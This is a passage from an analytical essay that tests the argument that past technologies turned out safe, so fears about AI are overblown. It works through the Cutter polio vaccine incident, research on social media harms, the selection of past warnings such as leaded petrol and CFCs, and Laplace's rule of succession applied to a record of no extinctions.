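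The government set up a surveillance unit on April 28, with help from every state and more than 40 laboratories. Its evidence against the vaccine soon became overwhelming. In 40 of the 61 vaccinated people who became paralysed, the paralysis began in the limb that had received the injection. The same thing had happened to 23 of 32 monkeys in an earlier experiment with live virus. Laboratories almost always found type I polio, the type for which manufacturers had used the virulent strain. The cases also clustered in particular batches, or lots. These are some of the lots that school clinics used:

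| Cutter lot | Injections | Polio cases, including contacts | Cases per 100,000 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6039 or 6058 | 44,000 | 67 | 152 |
| 6038 | 61,000 | 9 | 15 |
| 6037 | 63,000 | 9 | 14 |
| 5721 | 34,000 | 0 | 0 |

By October 1955, investigators had linked 204 cases and 11 deaths to Cutter's vaccine. The total later rose to 260 cases, 192 of them with paralysis. Only 94 of these people had received the vaccine themselves, while 126 were relatives of vaccinated children and 40 had caught the virus elsewhere in the community. Some accounts give a far higher number of infections. Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, another review of Offit's book, puts it at 40,000, but most people who catch polio have mild symptoms or none, and nobody was counting them at the time.

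The recall was quick and helped children who had not yet had their injections, but it was too late for most of the victims. *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis* (Nathanson and Hall, 1955) lists 194 cases with a known vaccination date, and 172 of those were traced to injections on or before April 24, the day before officials heard of the first case. Symptoms usually took a week or so to appear, so even a perfect warning system would have been too late for many of them.

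### New rules for vaccine makers

On May 7 the Surgeon General suspended all polio vaccination. Doctors had given more than four million injections by then, about 405,000 of them with Cutter's vaccine. Officials began releasing vaccine again on May 13 under stricter safety standards, and mass vaccination resumed in the autumn. Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported that the Public Health Service blamed its own inadequate tests as well as the vaccine.

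Manufacturers now had to provide a full production history and show consistently good safety results. The government also enlarged the office that supervised vaccines. To address the filtering problem, one rule required manufacturers to filter the virus no more than 72 hours before starting to inactivate it, which left less time for clumps to form again. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 630) in 1996.

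By November 1955, Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any lot released under the new standards. They also had early signs that the vaccine worked. In New York State outside the city, paralytic polio struck 4.0 of every 100,000 vaccinated children and 20.9 of every 100,000 unvaccinated children. Parents who chose vaccination might have differed from those who didn't, so the investigators also looked at cases by age. Most of the vaccine had gone to children aged seven and eight, and paralytic polio had dropped sharply at just those ages. In 1957 the United States had 5,485 polio cases, about 90 percent fewer than in 1952.

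The investigators were less open about another manufacturer. Langmuir and colleagues wrote that one lot of Wyeth's vaccine was under strong suspicion, although tests found no live virus in it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that officials kept 37 cases linked to Wyeth confidential. In the case against Cutter, a jury found that the company had not been negligent, since it had followed all the guidelines, but held it liable because its vaccine had caused the disease it was supposed to prevent. Offit argues that this precedent later nearly destroyed the American vaccine industry. Treanor finds this convincing and credits a federal compensation programme with keeping manufacturers in business.

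### What vaccines show about correcting failures

The 1954 trial was large enough to have exposed a fault like Cutter's. More than 400,000 children received the real vaccine. If it had caused polio as often as Cutter's did, in about one in 5,000 people injected, there would have been about 80 cases. No such outbreak occurred, because the trial vaccine was safe. Researchers had tested Salk's design under close supervision, and Cutter then made the vaccine badly without that supervision. A trial can't show that a product is safe if the company later makes it differently.

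The government could still correct the mistake, because the harm was visible and limited. Paralysis in a recently injected arm is easy to notice, and investigators used lot numbers to trace the source. Officials could also stop the programme with an announcement. The virus spread to families but not much further, partly because most older people had already had polio and were immune. If nobody had been immune to the virus, recalling the remaining bottles would not have stopped the epidemic. The same worry applies to pathogens that escape from laboratories.

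Even visible and limited harm can continue for a long time if people think the alternative is worse. In the 1960s American doctors switched to an oral polio vaccine made from weakened live virus. It was cheap and effective, but it paralysed about eight or nine Americans a year. The country kept using it until 2000, long after natural polio had disappeared there.

Vaccines are also unusual because their makers set out to reduce one known danger, and regulators allow a vaccine to be sold only after trials have compared its risks with that danger. Most inventors have not had to pass such a test. Trials also keep many bad vaccines out of the history people now cite. In 1935, American researchers tried two earlier polio vaccines on thousands of children and gave up after some of the children became paralysed or died. Few people who praise the success of vaccines have heard of these two. That success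 is partly a success of regulation, so people who cite it to reassure others about AI should want AI companies to face similar tests.

### The internet and the economy

Governments didn't test the internet before people used it, and nobody built it to reduce one particular danger. Its early supporters expected it to improve almost everything. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told governments in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* that they had no authority online, and imagined a society fairer than theirs. In 2000 President Bill Clinton compared China's efforts to control the internet to nailing jelly to a wall. China's government now blocks much of the foreign internet for about a billion users.

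Productivity growth in the United States sped up for about ten years, though investors had expected a "new economy" with permanently faster growth. Output per hour grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, and by about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Economists attribute much of the acceleration to computers and networks. Growth fell to about 1.3 percent a year in the following decade, while smartphones and social media were spreading.

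One explanation for the productivity slowdown is that statisticians miss the internet's benefits because search engines, maps and video are free. Chad Syverson tested this in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). By 2015, the slowdown was costing the United States almost $3 trillion of output a year, and he found that plausible estimates of the value of free digital services came to only a fraction of that. Productivity growth had also slowed in many other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that relied heavily on information technology. The internet may well have raised productivity, but not by enough to keep it growing quickly.

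Even so, people value some of these services highly. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked large numbers of Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up each service. The median answer for a year without search engines was $17,530, compared with $8,414 for email and $322 for social media. We can't add up these answers to get the internet's value to society, because most of the choices were hypothetical and someone who loses search while everyone else keeps it is at a disadvantage at work. But they do suggest that people value search and email much more than social media, the most controversial of the three.

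### A month without Facebook

Researchers can test what social media does to people by paying some of them to leave it. Several earlier experiments had fewer than 300 participants, and one lasted only three minutes. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger one before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers then randomly chose some of those willing to do it for about $100, paid them to leave, and checked that they stayed away.

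Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time online overall. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarized. They also reported being slightly happier. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

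After the experiment, participants used Facebook less than the comparison group, and the payment they wanted for staying off it had fallen by 14 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media*. Both changes suggest that people had overestimated how much they would miss it. The researchers seem to have become more cautious in interpreting this. In a working paper, Allcott and colleagues called any such bias minor compared with Facebook's large consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay). In the published version, they conclude that standard measures may overstate that surplus.

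Participants knew whether they had left Facebook, which could have affected how they described their mood, and the main comparison excluded people who would have demanded much more than $100 to leave. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025), a later experiment with about 35,000 users, found smaller gains. Six weeks away improved people's emotional state only slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

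These experiments also can't show what would happen if everyone left together. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students about this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). The students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it, but they were willing to pay $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. So people can refuse to give up a technology and still wish that nobody had it. The track-record argument is mistaken about social media when it treats continued use as proof of benefit, as it often does.

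### The dispute over adolescents

The most heated disagreement about the internet is over its effect on teenagers. In 2011, 36 percent of girls in American high schools said in a government survey that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless during the past year. By 2021, the figure was 57 percent. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause. He says that between about 2010 and 2015, adolescents moved much of their social life onto phones, slept less, saw their friends less and compared themselves constantly with others.

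Timing alone can't establish the cause, but some better evidence supports Haidt. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. But these college students were using a much simpler website, so the result may not apply to a 13-year-old with TikTok.

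Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, rejected Haidt's conclusion in her 2024 *Nature* review of his book. She pointed out that large studies usually find small or no links between social media and mental health, and that young people who are already unhappy may use it more. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined data on more than 350,000 adolescents in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), one of the largest analyses. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being.

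A correlation this small could still matter. Suppose that social media lowers the well-being of 5 percent of adolescents by 0.3 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest. It would then explain 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.3², or about 0.4 percent, of the variation in well-being. In the United States, more than a million adolescents would be noticeably worse off. Orben and Przybylski also combined social media with television and games, so one of the three could have a larger effect than their figure suggests. But a small correlation is equally compatible with no harm at all.

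A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in late 2023 that research did not show that social media had changed adolescent health across the population, though the committee accepted that it could harm some young people. That seems about right. Social media probably hurts some adolescents, but the evidence is too weak to blame it for most of the rise in unhappiness.

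### Has the internet turned out well?

Most people would probably choose the internet we have over no internet at all. Search, email and maps are so useful that few people would give them up to be rid of TikTok. But that judgment covers the whole internet up to now, and it can change. Someone who judged printing when it was as old as the web is today would have been writing in about 1485, two years before the *Malleus Maleficarum* was published and more than thirty years before the Reformation. The internet of 1996 was also very different from today's, so the good results of early email and websites are weak evidence about the effects of social media.

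Engineers can correct some of the internet's failures much as officials corrected Cutter's. In November 1988, a student's experimental program spread out of control and disabled several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of those then on the internet. Their owners noticed at once, and programmers found the flaws and shared repairs within days. By the end of the year, the US Defense Department had funded a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

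Any harm social media does to adolescents would be much harder to correct because it would be harder to recognize. Polio was rare in April, and Cutter's victims fell ill within weeks, often with paralysis in the injected limb. Depression is common, has many causes and can take years to develop, and its symptoms don't show whether social media caused it. Most teenagers also started using social media at around the same time, so there were few similar teenagers who didn't use it to compare them with. Cutter could recall its vaccine within days, but a social media company would have to give up some revenue based on evidence that its own experts could dispute.

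Some governments have acted before the dispute is settled. In December 2025, almost twenty years after Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over, Australia began requiring the largest platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. If the ban works, researchers will be able to study what happens when a whole group of friends leaves at once.

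## Were the people who warned against past technologies wrong?

Parents who worry about social media often hear that people once worried about novels and radio too. People who make the false-alarm version of the track-record argument respond to worries about AI in the same way. Two of the best known are the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who both cite a long list of past warnings that now look foolish.

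### Andreessen, LeCun and the failed warnings

In a16z's *Why AI will save the world* (2023), Andreessen writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. By this he means a fear, spread from person to person, that the technology will destroy the world or society. He adds that a moral panic is irrational by nature because it inflates what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). His oldest example is the myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire. Andreessen grants that fire can burn down a city, but says it also kept people warm and made civilization possible, which he thinks the myth ignores.

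LeCun gave more examples in Toronto in June 2023, at a public debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), he and Melanie Mitchell argued against Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio that it does not. LeCun said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church feared it would lose control of dogma because of printing, and that people thought nobody could breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. Bengio objected that AI was different because it might design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

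Some critics call this the argument from overestimation:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

Neither Andreessen nor LeCun relies on the failed warnings alone. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes. LeCun told The Hub before the debate that his main point was about engineering. Making AI safe is like making turbojets safe, he said, and nobody could have explained how to do that in 1930, before anyone had built one. But the failed warnings are still the reason both men give for being suspicious of the next warning before hearing what it is.

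### How the examples are chosen

Both men cite Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper clippings about fears of new things. The people who run it believe that looking at old fears is the best antidote to new ones. They invite readers to send in clippings, and their backers support the project "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". They state no rule for which fears to include. Some of the clippings don't warn of danger. HumanProgress mentions one from 1809 that only doubted gas lighting and one from 1839 that only doubted anaesthesia.

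The nine scares in Dossier's essay come from Techlashed, Andrew Maynard's online timeline of moral panics. Dossier reports that Maynard built much of the site with AI. The timeline lists technologies because they frightened people, so one that did great damage before anybody panicked has no obvious place on it.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng has praised Pessimists Archive for documenting the alarm over "many beneficial innovations". His description is fair, but the focus on beneficial innovations is also the main objection to using the collection as evidence. Lists of past panics include writing, trains and computers because those technologies turned out well. When a warning proves right, people stop calling it a panic. This survivorship bias reduces the first premise to the claim that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe. To apply that claim to AI, we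 would already have to know that AI is safe, which is what the argument is supposed to show.

Selective examples can also mislead in the other direction. *Techno-Optimism Archive* (Łukasik, 2026) collects press reports that promised new technologies would solve social, political and economic problems. Someone who read nothing else might conclude that every promise about AI is hype. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* comes close to this mistake by arguing that most new things are bad because 90 percent of startups and most new consumer products fail, even though a product that nobody buys has not hurt anyone.

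Some famous panics may also have been smaller than their reputation suggests. Quillette's essay mentions that the Pessimists Archive podcast includes the telephone among the inventions people feared. But Heisel (2026), in *Americans Didn’t Panic About the Telephone. We Didn’t Need To*, found no evidence of panic in more than 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that mentioned telephones during their first thirty years. The story that Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion terrified America is also doubtful, since Freethink cites a ratings survey in which only 2 percent of 5,000 households were listening. Socrates is a poor example of an opponent of writing, because, as WIRED's *The Myth of Technophobia* recounts, he attributes the warning that writing would harm memory to a king in a fable.

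### Warnings that were right

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died from making the compound at a New Jersey refinery, and the next year the US Surgeon General called a conference about it. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. A government committee examined some drivers and garage workers, saw no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. The lead industry then paid for most of that research. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol only in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

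People ignored the danger of asbestos for even longer. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain introduced its first rules on the dust in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. About 5,000 people a year in Britain still die of diseases it caused.

Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators. CFCs passed every ordinary safety test, and nobody gave a serious warning about them for more than forty years. They later turned out to be destroying the ozone layer. A collection of warnings from 1930, whether right or wrong, would therefore not include CFCs.

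These cases don't show that warnings are usually right, and opponents of AI can pick examples as selectively as its supporters do.

Defenders of the argument make a better case when, instead of listing more past panics, they point out that there are far more bad ways to build an engine than good ones, and that engineers found the good ones by trying designs and correcting them. Engines caught fire in every kind of vehicle until designers added firewalls and extinguishing systems. Even fighter jets carry this equipment, although its weight slows them down. So people who thought the first version of a technology was dangerous were often right, and it turned out well because engineers fixed it.

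This is the adaptation version of the track-record argument, and it fits vaccines and electric wiring well but airships badly. The R101, a British airship, crashed in France in 1930 and burned, killing 48 of the 54 people on board. The *Hindenburg* caught fire in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36. Both contained hydrogen. Engineers knew that helium would not burn, but it was scarce and did not protect airships from bad weather. The *Akron*, an American airship filled with helium, went down in a storm in 1933, killing 73. Aeroplanes improved faster, and passengers moved to them. Using airships to argue that new technologies are unsafe and impossible to fix would be about as good an argument as the one from trains.

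LeCun told The Hub that in the 1950s there were serious ideas for nuclear-powered cars and a nuclear-powered rocket, Project Orion, and that people abandoned both as too dangerous. (Orion would have flown by exploding nuclear bombs behind it, which the test-ban treaty of 1963 prohibited.) He finds these cases reassuring because he takes them as evidence that people will also abandon AI if they can't make it safe. They may, but if nuclear cars were too dangerous, some of the people who worried about them were right. Their warnings will never appear in a collection of silly fears, because nobody ever drove a nuclear car and found it safe.

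### Predictions that came true anyway

A warning usually combines a prediction about what a technology will do with a judgment that this would be bad. People can later reject the judgment even though the prediction was correct. In the 1470s Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe, complained that printed books were so cheap that even young girls could learn sinfulness from Ovid, according to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*. Young girls can read Ovid now, as he warned, but hardly anyone thinks this is bad.

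The blogger algon33 argues in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025) that many of the predictions people now mock came true: books made people worse at memorizing poems, television and the internet damaged their ability to read difficult works, coffee shops bred revolution, and machines put textile workers out of work. He still thinks nearly all these changes were worth it. But he adds that this is a judgment by modern values, and that people in earlier centuries might think our lives poorer without the singing and recitation they knew.

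The claim about textile workers holds up well. The Luddites, who smashed machinery in the 1810s, were mostly skilled men. The government sent some 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. In Yorkshire the Luddites' leaders were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears. By the croppers' own count, about a third of them had no work by 1817, and most of the rest had only part-time work. The number of hand-loom cotton weavers in Britain also fell, from roughly 240,000 in the 1820s to about 40,000 by 1850. The Luddites were worried about their own trades, and those trades disappeared, though a prediction of permanent mass unemployment would have been wrong.

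The coffee example is only half right. Charles II of England ordered coffeehouses to close at the end of 1675 because customers were spreading stories that defamed his government, but he withdrew the order within days after protests. Thirteen years later, a revolution removed his brother from the throne. In Paris, Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside the Café de Foy two days before the fall of the Bastille in 1789. So rulers were right that people would plot over coffee. But the English revolution also depended on a Dutch army, and the French one followed a financial crisis and a steep rise in the price of bread. Coffeehouses gave angry people somewhere to meet, but they didn't destroy the social order on their own.

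### Warnings that people acted on

A correct warning can also look false if people act on it in time, because the predicted harm never happens. The warning about the ozone layer is the best example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production.

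In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Instead, scientists now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. We know the warning was not a false alarm like bicycle face because scientists saw the damage begin, understood its cause, and watched chlorine in the atmosphere decline after factories stopped making CFCs. Someone who remembers only the warning and the absence of disaster could mistake it for one.

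The evidence about the millennium bug, or Y2K, is much less clear. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so some computers would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little broke on New Year's Day. Many of the programmers who did the work say the repairs were the reason. The economist John Quiggin disagrees, and points out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries depended less on computers and often used software that American suppliers had already fixed.

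The Y2K warnings were right about the fault but probably exaggerated its consequences. The fault caused a computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A few errors like this don't show that power grids and banks would have collapsed without repairs. Quiggin's comparison suggests that a cheaper policy of fixing essential systems first, and others as they failed, would have worked nearly as well.

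### What the coffee comparison could prove

algon33 notes that LeCun has also compared fears of AI with fears of coffee. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to work out how any argument of this form could succeed. Taken literally, the argument is that people once worried about coffee and were wrong, so people who worry about AI are wrong too. Alexander compares this to arguing that someone once wrongly denied that halibut is a fish, so AI is also a fish.

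The example shows that fears can be mistaken, but that refutes only someone who is completely certain that AI is dangerous, and few people are. The speaker may instead hope to remind listeners of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander argues that this would help only if the speaker established that panics are more common than cases in which people ignored a real danger, such as tobacco. He doubts that anyone has done this or could.

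He also considers whether coffee might be a small piece of evidence that adds up with others. He answers that this depends on how the speaker found the example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that either 90 percent of past warnings were false or only 20 percent were, and we are unsure which. If we draw nine warnings at random, the probability that all nine are false is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent, on the first hypothesis, and 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, on the second. Drawing nine false warnings would therefore give a likelihood ratio of about 750,000, which ought to convince almost anyone that most past warnings were false.

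Now suppose someone searches a hundred warnings for nine false ones. The search will almost certainly succeed under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the nine examples are almost no evidence either way. A collection like Pessimists Archive is much closer to this second case.

Alexander applies the same test to his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had liked the story, but he admits that it is no better than the one about coffee as evidence that superintelligent AI is possible.

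### False alarms and missed ones

Deciding whether to act on warnings takes more than knowing how often they are false, because acting on a false warning and ignoring a true one can do very different amounts of harm. LeCun's example of a harmful false alarm was the Ottoman Empire, which he said had banned the printing press and, according to some historians, declined faster as a result. Kathryn Schwartz found in 2017 that the usual story, in which sultans issued bans in 1485 and 1515, depended on later European writers and not on any surviving decree. Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century. Ibrahim Müteferrika opened the first press for Turkish books in the 1720s, with the sultan's permission, but printed only 17 titles. Scribes already supplied the few people who could read, so weak demand may explain the delay as well as fear does.

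Nuclear power is a better-documented example. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity within a few years. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Their estimate depends on a model of which power stations would have run without the closures. Chernobyl had shown that nuclear accidents were a real danger. But the German reactors would have had to be extremely dangerous for closing them to justify that many deaths, and nothing in their history suggests that they were.

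Missing a real danger can do much more harm. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points each, or 824 million points in total. They had to infer many people's exposure from old surveys of lead in blood, but even half their estimate would be 412 million points.

Suppose that ignoring a true warning does ten times as much harm as acting on a false one, and that acting on a true warning prevents the harm. Then a warning is worth acting on if it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being true. In the invented table of 100 technologies used earlier, 8 of the 26 serious warnings were true, so all 26 would be worth acting on, even though most were false alarms. But if the imagined harm is large enough, this reasoning seems to justify expensive action on almost any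 far-fetched story, and Alexander concedes that nobody has a good theory of where to stop.

### What a fair count would need

To find out how often warnings are right, researchers would have to choose the warnings before looking at what happened. They might take every warning about a new technology in certain newspapers, scientific journals and government hearings between 1900 and 1950. For each one they would record the predicted harm, its severity and its timing, ideally without knowing the outcome. They would then check whether the harm occurred, using separate categories for harms that people prevented and for cases like Y2K that nobody can settle. They would also have to look for harmful technologies that nobody warned about, such as CFCs.

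Nobody seems to have done all this. Heisel came fairly close for one invention, the telephone, because he read the headlines whether or not they were alarming, but it was already a famous success when he chose it. In a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 health and environmental warnings that others had called false alarms. They judged only four to be clear false alarms, including the American swine flu scare of 1976. Many of the others concerned real risks or questions that scientists had not yet settled. Because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of supposed false alarms, their result can't show how often warnings in general are false, but it suggests that people apply the label too freely.

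Even a perfect count of past warnings would need to separate them by kind. Henderson was a specialist in poisonous gases, and Molina and Rowland could describe each step by which CFCs would destroy ozone. The doctors who warned cyclists about bicycle face had nothing comparable. An average accuracy rate for all these warnings would be too low for the scientists and too high for the doctors, so someone deciding how seriously to take a warning about AI would first have to ask which kind it resembles.

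## How much does a record without extinction prove?

Counting past warnings is difficult because someone has to decide what each warning meant and whether it came true. Counting human extinctions is easier, and there have been none. That record proves little, even if we treat it as ordinary data, like a test in which no light bulbs failed, and ignore for now that nobody could have recorded an extinction. The sample of past technologies is small, and the technologies differ from one another.

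### Twenty-four technologies and no extinctions

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar published a well-known list of 24 general-purpose technologies in *Economic Transformations* (2005). It begins with the domestication of plants and animals, ends with biotechnology and nanotechnology, and includes printing, electricity, the computer and the internet. Some later versions add money and AI, making 26. Nanotechnology had hardly begun to change the economy in 2005, so counting all 24 as finished cases favors the track-record argument.

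To get a probability for the next technology, suppose that each one has the same unknown chance, p, of causing human extinction. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to handle such problems in the eighteenth century. He started by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the chance is p, the probability of n technologies in a row without an extinction is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record therefore counts heavily against high values of p and hardly at all against very low ones. Bayes' theorem gives each value a weight of (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, where the factor n + 1 makes the weights add up to one. The probability that the next technology causes extinction is the average of p under these weights:

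∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

We can get the same answer without calculus. Suppose we mark a random point on a ruler and let its distance from the left end stand for p. For each technology, we throw a dart that lands at random along the ruler, and we count an extinction if it lands to the left of the mark. After n technologies without an extinction, the mark is the leftmost of n + 1 points. The next dart is equally likely to land in any of the n + 2 places in the order, so its chance of landing to the left of the mark is 1 / (n + 2).

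After 24 technologies without an extinction, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/26 chance, or 3.8 percent, that the next one will cause extinction. After only three, it gives 1/5, or 20 percent. The shorter record may be the relevant one, because perhaps very few past technologies could have killed everyone.

Another approach, which avoids Laplace's starting assumption, is to find the highest rate that would not make the record surprising. If p were 11.7 percent, 24 technologies would all pass without an extinction only 5 percent of the time, because (1 − 0.117)²⁴ is about 0.05. Statisticians call 11.7 percent the 95 percent upper bound. Even if one in ten transformative technologies wiped out the species, people would have about an 8 percent chance of surviving 24 of them. With only three cases, the upper bound rises to 63 percent.

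The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so it falls slowly as the record grows. Bringing it down to one in a thousand would take almost 3,000 transformative technologies without an extinction.

Physicists ran into a similar difficulty with a much longer record. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in 2000, some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more of the same. One reassuring argument was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. The physicist Adrian Kent examined this argument in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). If the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon,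 which would have had almost no chance of surviving them. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, then on the physicists' most cautious assumptions the expected number of dangerous strangelets was only about one, and the Moon had a 37 percent chance of surviving. Its survival therefore ruled out a high risk of destroying the Earth but not a 1 in 10,000 risk, which most people would think far too high for a physics experiment.

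### The effect of the starting assumption

Laplace's assumption that every value of p is equally likely is a prior, meaning a set of beliefs held before seeing the data. It is a strange prior for this question because it makes a 90 percent chance of extinction from each new technology as plausible as a 1 percent chance, even for technologies like the water wheel.

A common alternative is the statistician Harold Jeffreys's prior, which gives consistent answers whether the rate is measured as a probability, as odds or in some other way. It puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, and changes the formula to 0.5 / (n + 1). Another approach gives a probability of one half to the possibility that no technology will ever cause human extinction, and uses Laplace's assumption for the other half. After n cases without extinction, the probability that technology can cause extinction at all has fallen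 to 1 / (n + 2). Multiplying this by Laplace's chance for the next case gives 1 / (n + 2)².

| Prior | Chance for the next case after 24 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely (Laplace) | 3.8% | 20% |
| More weight near 0 and 1 (Jeffreys) | 2% | 12.5% |
| Half the weight on a rate of exactly zero | 0.15% | 4% |

The same 24 technologies support estimates that differ by a factor of about 25, depending on what someone believed beforehand. With thousands of cases, people who started with Laplace's or Jeffreys' prior would reach almost the same small number. With only 24 cases, or three, much of the answer comes from the prior. People who cite history as evidence of a very low risk usually get most of their confidence from their prior, and so does anyone who cites 3.8 percent as alarming.

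None of these figures is an estimate of the risk from AI. They would be if we knew only that AI was the next item on the list, but we know much more about it.

### Cases of the same kind

Counting more technologies lowers the estimated risk of extinction. The United States has granted more than 12 million patents, and no patented invention has caused human extinction. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of less than one in 12 million that the next invention will. Almost nobody would accept this as the risk from a new kind of virus, because most of those patents were for things like hinges and corkscrews.

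But the rule of succession requires exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable for someone who, before knowing the outcomes, has no reason to treat any of them differently. Balls drawn from a well-mixed bag are exchangeable because we would think the third ball as likely to be red as the tenth, and changing the order of any sequence of colours would not change the probability we gave it. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone who regards an unlimited series of cases this way must reason as if they all shared one unknown rate. Applying Laplace's rule to technologies assumes that they all share such a rate, p.

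We can test the assumption by imagining that we know what each of the 24 technologies does but not how it turned out. We would worry more about biotechnology than about lean production, a method of running factories with less stock and waste. So we don't regard the 24 as exchangeable, and the fact that lean production didn't cause extinction should not make us feel much safer about biotechnology.

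Printing could not have killed everyone, so the probability that people would survive it was practically 100 percent, whether AI is very dangerous or perfectly safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the fact that people survived printing doesn't change the probability of extinction from AI. If all 24 technologies were like printing, there would be no relevant cases, and Laplace's rule would return one half, its starting value before any data, which is not a sensible estimate of anything.

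Harmless technologies can still be weak evidence that AI won't kill everyone. If people keep inventing technologies and hardly any turn out to be capable of killing everyone, then technologies that dangerous are probably rare. This should reassure someone who knows only that AI is new. But it matters much less to someone who has studied how AI works, just as a disease's rarity matters less to a doctor who has seen the patient's scan.

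Laplace used his rule to calculate that, after 5,000 years of daily sunrises, the odds of another one tomorrow were about 1.8 million to one, but he added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what makes the sun rise. Knowing how something works can also make a clean record less reassuring. A woman on her hundredth birthday has woken up about 36,500 mornings in a row, so the rule gives her roughly a 1 in 36,500 chance of dying before the next. Her real chance is closer to 1 in 1,000, since about a third of people aged 100 die within a year. The rule underestimates her risk because it treats her days as exchangeable, even though her body has changed.

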